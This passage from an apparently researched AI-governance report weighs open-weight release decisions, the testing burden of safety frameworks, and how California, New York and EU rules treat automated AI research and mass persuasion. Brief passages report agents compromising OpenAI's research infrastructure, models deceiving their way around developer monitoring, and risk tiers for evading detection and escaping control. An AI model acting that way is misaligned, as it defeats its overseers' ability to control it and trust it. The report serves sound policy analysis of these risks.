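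Hosting is the best of the three choices because it provides early benefits without giving up control. The original theory compared all-or-nothing choices. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) found that some of its conclusions must be modified when a decision-maker can choose among many levels of development. AI companies have a similar range of choices. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open-weight models, proposes starting with limited access to a hosted model, widening access under monitoring, and finally publishing the weights if the evidence supports it. A company could also let customers train a hosted model for their own purposes without giving them the weights. Thinking Machines sells a service of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

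OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that delaying a release lets a developer learn about a model's risks while it still controls the model and can act on what it learns. In early August 2026, before it had confirmed the danger, OpenAI slowed Astra's development and release because it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, testing had shown that Astra could find two previously unknown software flaws and use them together. OpenAI had also strengthened its safeguards and decided to restrict the model's most powerful cyber tools, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

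### When waiting does not help

If the company learns nothing by waiting, delay has no value in this example. After one period, it faces the same 2% chance of losing 1,000 but has only one period of benefits left. Publishing then would be worth 10 − 20, or −10, which is worse than never publishing. The company should therefore publish immediately if the possible loss is below 1,000 and never publish if it is above 1,000.

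Waiting usually resolves only some of the uncertainty, so its value depends on the tests the company runs in the meantime. Suppose the company tests the model while it waits and publishes if the model passes. If the test catches 90% of hazardous models and never fails a safe one, waiting is worth about 7.8. If it catches only half, waiting is worth about −0.1, which is no better than publishing immediately.

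Delaying a release may reveal little about the risks from some indirect pathways. A model that accelerates AI research may reveal its danger only through a later model, so storing it unused for six months would teach the company little. The company could learn more by using the model internally under close supervision and checking whether the company's safeguards were keeping up. With persuasion, the company can measure effects on ordinary opinions within weeks, but it might wait years without learning whether one official in 5,000 would obey a dangerous request.

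The calculation also requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it for indirect risks. The next table shows how much the result depends on that probability.

| Chance of the hazard | Publish now | Wait | Host now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 19.9 |
| 2% | 0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 10% | −80 | 9 | 9 |

Publishing is better than waiting if the chance is below about 1%. A company that cannot tell whether it is 0.1% or 10% can still compare the two possible mistakes. Waiting loses about 9 if the chance is really 0.1%, while publishing loses 89 if it is really 10%. This favours waiting, but only if 10% is believable. Someone who thinks the chance could not exceed 0.5% would reject the comparison.

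The choice between publishing and hosting is easier. Hosting does better in every row, and would at any probability, because in this example it brings the same benefits as publishing and limits the loss. Critics of closed models would dispute that the benefits are the same.

### Precautionary principles

Environmental law contains a similar idea, the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a fairly weak version. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something potentially dangerous to show first that it is safe.

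In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version but argues that the strong one is paralysing. Precautions create risks of their own, so a rule against taking any unproven risk would forbid the precautions too. If a company publishes a model that is good at hacking, it may help attackers. If it withholds the model, defenders may fail to repair flaws that attackers then find. The company cannot prove that either choice is safe. Sunstein thinks the principle seems clear only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

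He proposed a narrower principle for irreversible harm in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), drawing on the economics of option value. When a harm may be irreversible and people can expect to learn more, they should be willing to give up something extra to keep their options open. How much extra depends on the size of the possible harm, the prospects for learning and how burdensome the precaution is. In the original example, a company facing a 2% chance of losing 1,000 should be willing to sacrifice up to 17.8 in benefits to host the model instead of publishing it.

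Sunstein's version fits safety frameworks better than the strong principle does. A company would need a better reason to publish a model's weights than to offer the same model as a hosted service, but it would not have to prove that the model will never contribute to a catastrophe. This stricter standard for publishing weights could apply to indirect risks as well as direct ones.

### When similar weights are already public

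One objection is that publishing a model adds little risk if people can already download an equally dangerous one. This marginal-risk argument can change the result of the calculation. If other models would cause 95% of the loss of 1,000 anyway, the new release adds only 50. Publishing now is then worth 19, and the company gains nothing by waiting.

Thinking Machines used this argument when it released its Inkling models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the models that would comply with harmful requests. Those versions were no more useful for weapons or hacking than existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. It did not treat comparing abilities as enough, so it also considered whether the new models would make dangerous abilities easier to use, for instance because people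 could customise the models or give them images and audio.

Cost matters for the same reason. On hacking tasks that both models could solve reliably, AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A cheaper new model might let an attacker make many more attempts, even if it is no more capable than existing ones.

Whether existing models are similar depends on the test. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that open-weight models have closed enough of the gap with closed models to be extremely useful for various hacking tasks. But Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test in July 2026, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. AISI estimated in the same month that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed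 ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

That delay gives defenders time to prepare. If a leading company published its best model, the danger might arrive only a few months sooner, but hospitals and power companies might have used those months to repair their software. The objection is therefore fairly strong for a model less capable than those already public, but weak for one at the frontier.

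If companies repeatedly judge new releases against the models already available, this leads to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about. Nobody can withdraw a published model, so each one becomes a permanent part of the baseline for judging the next. If each of ten releases raised an attacker's chance of success by a tenth of its previous level, a 1% chance would grow to 2.6%. Meta's 2026 inclusion criteria leave general-purpose AI out of the baseline, but its definition of an uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people, still gives the comparison group access to existing AI models.

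### The lasting costs of withholding a model

Delaying a release can also do permanent damage. The OECD notes that a policy's costs, as well as its benefits, may be irreversible. If an attacker steals medical records through a flaw that a defender would have found with the delayed tool, nobody can make those records private again.

Critics raised this point in April 2026, when Anthropic limited access to Mythos. Fortune (2026) reported that some security experts and software developers thought the world would be safer if every defender could use it. The decision also left one company to decide who could use one of the most advanced hacking tools ever developed.

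Such costs belong in the calculation, and they need not be large to change the result. Suppose the delay in the original example has a 1% chance of causing a separate loss of 1,000. Waiting is then worth 9.8 − 10, or −0.2, and is no longer better than publishing immediately.

However, a company can end most of the harms of withholding a model by releasing it later, and it can reduce them in the meantime by giving defenders early access. It has no similar way to reduce the harms of a mistaken open release. Concentrated power is the main harm of withholding that a later release might not end, because the delay could help to entrench it. This is a reason to have an outside body review access decisions, especially when the company that decides how long a delay lasts also benefits from it.

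### What openness adds

Open-weight models have benefits that hosted models do not fully provide. People can run them without sending private data to a developer, adapt them freely, and rely on them without worrying that the developer will change or retire them. Moonshot argues that they also help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. Outsiders can study open weights closely, and according to Thinking Machines, this is the only reason researchers know how easily users can remove a model's refusals.

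Suppose an open-weight model is worth 15 per period and a hosted one is worth 10. With a 2% chance of the hazard, publishing immediately is worth 30 − 20, or 10. Hosting the model for one period and publishing it if it proves safe is worth 10 + 14.7 − 2, or 22.7. Publishing immediately is better only if the chance of the hazard is below about 0.6%. The extra benefits of openness are therefore a good reason to immediately publish models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, but for other models they mostly support publishing later.

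This assumes that the later release happens. A company that profits from hosting may keep finding reasons to wait, so supporters of openness could reasonably ask it to state in advance what evidence would lead it to publish. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should move a model from one stage to the next, but it plans to publish more detailed criteria.

### Tiny probabilities of huge losses

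People can also use expected-value arguments to justify stopping any product if they are free to invent a loss of any size. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion is an expected loss of 1,000, which is fifty times the most the release in the example could earn. Philosophers call a related problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger gets someone's money by promising an absurdly large reward.

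The same reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. Someone could claim a one-in-a-million chance that withholding the model would delay a discovery worth a billion. The two claims cancel out, and nobody has evidence to choose between them.

A framework can avoid much of this problem by requiring a description of how the harm would occur, with at least some steps that a company can test. The estimated probability should then come from evidence about those steps, not from how bad the outcome would be. This does not settle how small a probability must be before a company may ignore it. Aviation regulators act on risks far below one in a million, but they have data from many millions of flights. For automated research or persuasion, an estimate that small would be mostly guesswork, and it might justify a minor precaution but not a permanent ban.

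### Moonshot's precautions with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in late October 2026 and published its weights in November. It had removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and simulated practice tasks, but kept the model's general coding skills. The company wanted to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot also trained a similar version without these cuts, which let it measure their effect.

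| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also lowered its score from above that of DeepSeek's open-weight model to below it, so on this test Moonshot did not release anything more capable than what people could already download. But the released model was still far better at hacking than K3, and an attacker who can make several attempts may hardly notice the difference between success rates of 90.5% and 81%.

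AISI's tests are less reassuring. In December, its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Mythos 5 was at the frontier of closed models in June 2026, and K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach its level. On this evidence, Moonshot did extend what open-weight models could do, although better closed models existed by then.

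The effect was probably modest in part because hacking relies heavily on general coding skill. Thinking Machines suggests that removing training data may work better in biology, where a model needs specific facts about procedures and materials that it cannot easily infer. The effect may also have been modest because K3.1 Pro began as K3 and presumably kept whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

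Moonshot may also have had political reasons for its caution, since China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier. Whatever its motive, Moonshot reduced a dangerous ability before an irreversible release, without waiting for its own model to cause a disaster, and published a measurement of the effect.

### Similar steps for research ability and persuasion

A developer could try the same method on research ability. It could train a model without papers about training large models or practice tasks in which one model improves another, then compare it with an unrestricted version on realistic research tasks.

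This would probably work less well than it did for hacking. AI research consists largely of writing and debugging code, which customers also want models to do. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one coding test, almost as high as Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot's precautions therefore addressed a direct danger but left in place much of the ability needed for automated research. Users could also easily restore missing knowledge by giving K3.1 Pro dozens of research papers, since it can read about a million tokens, or pieces of words, at once. The cuts would hamper safety researchers too, because they need many of the same skills.

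For research ability, the decision whether to publish the weights at all matters more. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks call for strong security against theft once a model reaches their thresholds for automated research. Publishing the weights would make that security pointless, so a company that followed these rules would have to keep such a model hosted. People who downloaded the weights would still need many chips to build a frontier model, but stopping them would then depend on controlling access to chips.

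To make a model less persuasive, a developer could avoid rewarding it for changing people's minds and leave persuasive conversations out of its training data. The benefit might be small, because the model could still supply plenty of facts, and users could apply published techniques for choosing the most persuasive reply. Open release would also remove identity checks and limits on automated conversations, which work only while the developer hosts the model.

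A developer could instead adapt OpenAI's worst-case test. Before publishing a model's weights, it would train the most persuasive version it could and compare it with the best open-weight models in trials with volunteers. If this version was much more persuasive, the developer could host the model at first and keep the limits on scale while researchers checked how long the effects lasted and whether repeated conversations made them stronger.

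## What a wider scope costs, and other ways to cover indirect risks

Covering a risk in a safety framework takes specialists' time, computing power and managers' attention, and may delay a product, so even a real danger may not justify a binding threshold.

### Testing time

A serious test takes weeks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most of the risks and testing methods it covers. Under the Code, testers should also know the field, for example through a doctorate or three years of relevant work. If AI shortened a model generation to 2.4 months, as in the earlier example, one such test would take more than a third of that time.

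Companies can run several tests at once if they hire enough people, but the same few executives must weigh all the results. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a nuclear plant has one clearly defined use, whereas frontier AI has so many uses that developers must choose among a far broader range of risks.

Persuasion takes much more extra work to assess than automated research. Companies already produce much of the evidence on automated research in their normal operations, whereas good persuasion experiments need thousands of volunteers. But the European code lets developers reuse any part of an earlier assessment that still applies.

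A narrow scope probably hasn't made the frameworks much more thorough, either. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks for SaferAI and scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, even for the few dangers it had chosen to cover. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54% overall, three times the median. The scores cover written commitments, and companies may do more than they promise. Still, the gap suggests that the frameworks are vague for reasons other than the number of risks they cover.

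Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. This gap is especially serious in a narrow framework, because a company that tests only for listed dangers could miss any that aren't on the list.

### False alarms and undeclared thresholds

If a threshold is vague or the test for it is poor, most alarms may be false. In an invented example, a company tests 20 models, one of which is dangerous. The test flags a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 20% of the time. On average it will flag 0.9 dangerous models and 3.8 safe ones, so only about one alarm in five is real. If each alarm delays a release by three months, the false ones add more than 11 months of needless delay in total. Managers who have seen several false alarms may ignore the next alarm.

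The same test is more useful if each alarm triggers a milder response, such as a three-week outside review while work continues. The false alarms would then take up about 11 weeks of reviewers' time without causing any delay. A company can therefore use a poor test to decide when to look more closely, but require better evidence before halting work.

Developers already tolerate some false alarms for direct risks. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

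A company may also avoid admitting that a model has reached a threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund report that this risk was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old version, reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Vaguer thresholds make it easier to give in to that incentive because outsiders can't show that the company is wrong.

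This is a good argument against requiring a halt at a vague persuasion threshold. For automated research, it supports a series of steps, where the early steps require so little that a company has no reason to deny reaching them.

### Competition

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic acted on this argument in the same revision. Its earlier policy had implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and the new one dropped that promise. The earlier policy started from strong safeguards but let Anthropic weaken them if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

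Anthropic weakened its commitments on automated research more than those on biological weapons. It still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. For automated research, it had promised that once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February version of its framework turned this into a recommendation for the whole industry and committed Anthropic only to pursuing certain goals on its safety roadmap. The difference probably has more to do with difficulty than with how direct the risks are. The biological protections were already in place, while nobody yet knew how to make the case for automated research.

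The competition argument therefore applies to burdensome promises about any risk, but is much weaker against testing and reporting. When Anthropic dropped the pause, it also began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, which suggests it did not expect openness to make it fall behind competitors. Reports can reveal research secrets, but a company can redact those.

Williams and Freund came to see the revision more favourably because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open. Stelling and colleagues see a similar danger in frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, since each company's concession can justify the next. A law or agreement that binds all the companies could solve this problem, but no single company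 can solve it by choosing its scope well.

### Dilution

A safety framework has authority partly because it covers so few harms. If a company had to consider halting a release over every kind of harm, managers would soon make exceptions, and might get used to making them for pathogen risks too.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025 and provides a rough check on this. The frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI explicitly covered automated AI research, and all six had capability thresholds. Covering one well-defined indirect risk evidently did not stop these companies from setting thresholds.

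Cohere and NVIDIA, by contrast, included unlawful discrimination in their frameworks, a harm that companies usually handle elsewhere. Neither framework had capability thresholds or conditions for halting a release. This is what we would expect if the dilution argument were right, but two companies are weak evidence. Both may also have felt less need for strict limits because neither was competing to build the most capable models.

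This objection applies more to persuasion than to automated research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA covered persuasion. The Frontier Model Forum argues that frameworks work best for risks that people in different countries broadly recognise, some of which international law already addresses. Manipulation fits that description poorly because people disagree so much about what harm it causes.

### Coverage without a binding threshold

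A company can commit to monitoring a risk without promising to halt a release over it. Automated research and persuasion call for different ways of doing this, mainly because the evidence on automated research is inside the company, while most of the evidence on persuasion is outside it.

Early-warning triggers suit automated research. Under the European code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, developers choose points at which to run quick tests, such as a date, a stage of development or an amount of training compute, and investigate further if the results are worrying. A company could also set a trigger based on how much of its own research AI does. OpenAI's research organisation began to use more agent-workdays than human workdays in about June 2026. A trigger at that point would have required a check on what the agents could access. In July, OpenAI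 discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The check might have missed the problem, but it would have taken little effort.

The code also requires developers to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, companies that signed the code have discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide forecast. The AI Futures Project heavily revised its forecasts during 2026, which suggests that forecasts about automated research would need frequent updating.

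Regular risk reports also work well for automated research. Anthropic promises one every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. A fixed schedule weakens the incentive to deny that a model has reached a threshold, because the company has to describe the risk either way. When Anthropic struggled in February 2026 to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could do an entry-level researcher's job, it chose to publish a report on sabotage. With a duty to report, Anthropic would have had to describe the risk even if it had been confident that the model couldn't do the job.

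The weakness of these reports is that the company writes them. Under the February policy, Anthropic needed an outside review only if it had significantly redacted the report and the model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams.

Outside assessment can make up for some of this. The European code requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless the model is no riskier than one the company has already assessed or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement. A similar rule for each tracked category would have required OpenAI to find evaluators for self-improvement too, or explain why it couldn't. METR's study of Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this work, but it took 11 weeks, too long to repeat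 for every model.

University researchers can test how persuasive a released model is without the developer's help, and they have produced most of the best evidence on persuasion. They mainly lack records of how people use the model and access to versions with fewer safeguards. The code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to those versions after release, but it doesn't require them to share usage records.

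OpenAI's Research Categories and Google's exploratory threshold suit persuasion because they let a company study a danger before it knows where to set a firm limit. Suppose a developer had set a provisional threshold at the level of expert human persuaders. The contest with champion debaters would have shown that AI had passed it, at least in text. The developer could have kept selling its model, but it would have had to find out whether the model was equally persuasive, look for campaigns that were exploiting this, and publish what it decided.

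Requiring companies to justify exclusions would help with both risks. For each serious danger it left out, a company would state which criterion the danger failed and what evidence would change its mind. In April 2025, OpenAI said only that persuasion did not fit its five criteria. Under this requirement, it would have had to say which one persuasion failed. The requirement would also apply to direct risks. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's February revision removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but outsiders could only guess at them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard to tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat.

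A written justification takes little time and delays no product. It gives critics something specific to dispute and gives the company a record to check when new evidence arrives. But a company can write a poor justification, so requiring one works best when an outside assessor or regulator reads it.

### California and New York

California's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or evading control.

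Faster AI research is not on that list. The law covers it only as a possible cause of a listed incident, for example if a company developed a model so quickly that its safeguards failed and the model escaped. The developer chooses its own thresholds and doesn't have to set one for a model's ability to do AI research.

The law does, however, cover a developer's internal use of its own models. The developer must address the risks of that use and send the state a summary of any assessment of them, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so the public does not see them.

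The law does not cover an AI campaign to sway an election, even if the winner later starts a war, because persuading voters is not one of the listed kinds of conduct. It would cover some other uses of persuasion, such as an unsupervised model tricking people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident, because the listed crimes include theft by false pretence.

The law also requires a developer to report within 15 days if a model uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody has been harmed, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. This is the clearest case in which the law covers an indirect pathway, and it covers the form of persuasion that a developer is best placed to prevent.

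New York's RAISE Act will have almost the same scope as California's law when its amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her agreement with the legislature brought the act into line with California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines catastrophic risk in the same terms, so it treats research acceleration and mass persuasion the same way. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

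Under both laws, a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as one. This gives companies a reason to promise less, because any ambitious commitment they add, such as one on persuasion, is one they could be penalized for breaking. The fines are small for companies of this size, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could do more damage.

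Another proposal, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, would reduce this problem by having the regulator set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. The standards would aim to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk, but they still wouldn't cover mass persuasion unless the legislature also changed the definition of catastrophic risk.

### The European code

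The European code is much broader. Companies that sign it must assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, using a list of examples that includes threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power.

The code clearly covers mass persuasion. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", so it covers both an election campaign and an attempt to mislead one official with authority over weapons.

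Under the code, automated research is covered as part of loss of control, which may emerge from a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models". The ability to automate AI research is also listed separately as a possible source of risk. Faster AI research that gave one company a decisive lead but left people firmly in control would not fall under any of the four specified risks, so a developer would have to identify it through the wider search.

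The code also treats indirect harm differently from Meta's old "direct result" rule. When identifying risks, developers must consider, among other characteristics, whether a risk can trigger others or start a chain reaction. The preamble recognises the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. Under the preamble, developers should also take current trends in AI research into account.

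| | Research acceleration | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Only as a contributor to a listed kind of incident | Outside, apart from some crimes such as large-scale fraud |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU code of practice | Inside, as a source of loss of control | Inside, as a specified risk |

The code's duties are also stricter. For each specified risk, a developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. But the developer sets the tiers and decides what is acceptable, so it could comply by setting a lenient standard unless the EU's AI Office objected. The code is voluntary, although it helps companies meet mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act.

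Measurable tiers for manipulation will be hard to write. The companies that signed the code have discussed how to construct realistic scenarios involving chatbots, apps and widely distributed AI content. At a later meeting on 17 July, the AI Office discussed supplementing pre-release tests with information about how models behave in the real world, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. This approach would suit persuasion, but it cannot replace the tiers that the code requires.

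### OpenAI's two lists

OpenAI reconciles the European list with its own by keeping two documents. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 adopts all four risks on the European list, while its Preparedness Framework has a shorter list and stronger commitments, including one to halt at the Critical level.

OpenAI's governance framework closely follows the European code's wording on weapons and cyberattacks. It follows the wording on manipulation less closely and leaves out high-stakes decision-makers, whom the code mentions. OpenAI's definition is open-ended enough to include them, but all of its examples concern the public, whom OpenAI has the least power to protect.

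OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but for manipulation it gives neither estimates nor tiers. The code requires estimates and measurable tiers for every specified risk, so the document alone falls short. But it is only a public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains for the EU, and the full version may contain more.

Self-improvement appears under loss of control, where OpenAI's three tiers describe how well a model can work alone and avoid detection. A model in the middle tier has roughly the impact of an expert working on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade several methods of detection. A model in the top tier surpasses leading experts at most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is escaping human control. None of the tiers mentions the pace of AI progress, so OpenAI's fivefold test for acceleration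 exists only in the Preparedness Framework.

The governance framework also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released. It covers some internal models, but only for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. A model that greatly accelerated OpenAI's research while obeying every instruction might not be covered before release.

This division probably makes some of OpenAI's commitments easier to change. California requires a company that materially changes the framework it must have under state law to publish a justification within 30 days, and OpenAI has designated its governance framework as that document. The rule therefore probably does not apply to the Preparedness Framework, which contains OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement and covered persuasion until OpenAI removed it. The same is probably true of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because Anthropic also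 has a separate compliance document. Extending the requirement to any published safety framework would close this gap and still let companies choose which risks to include.
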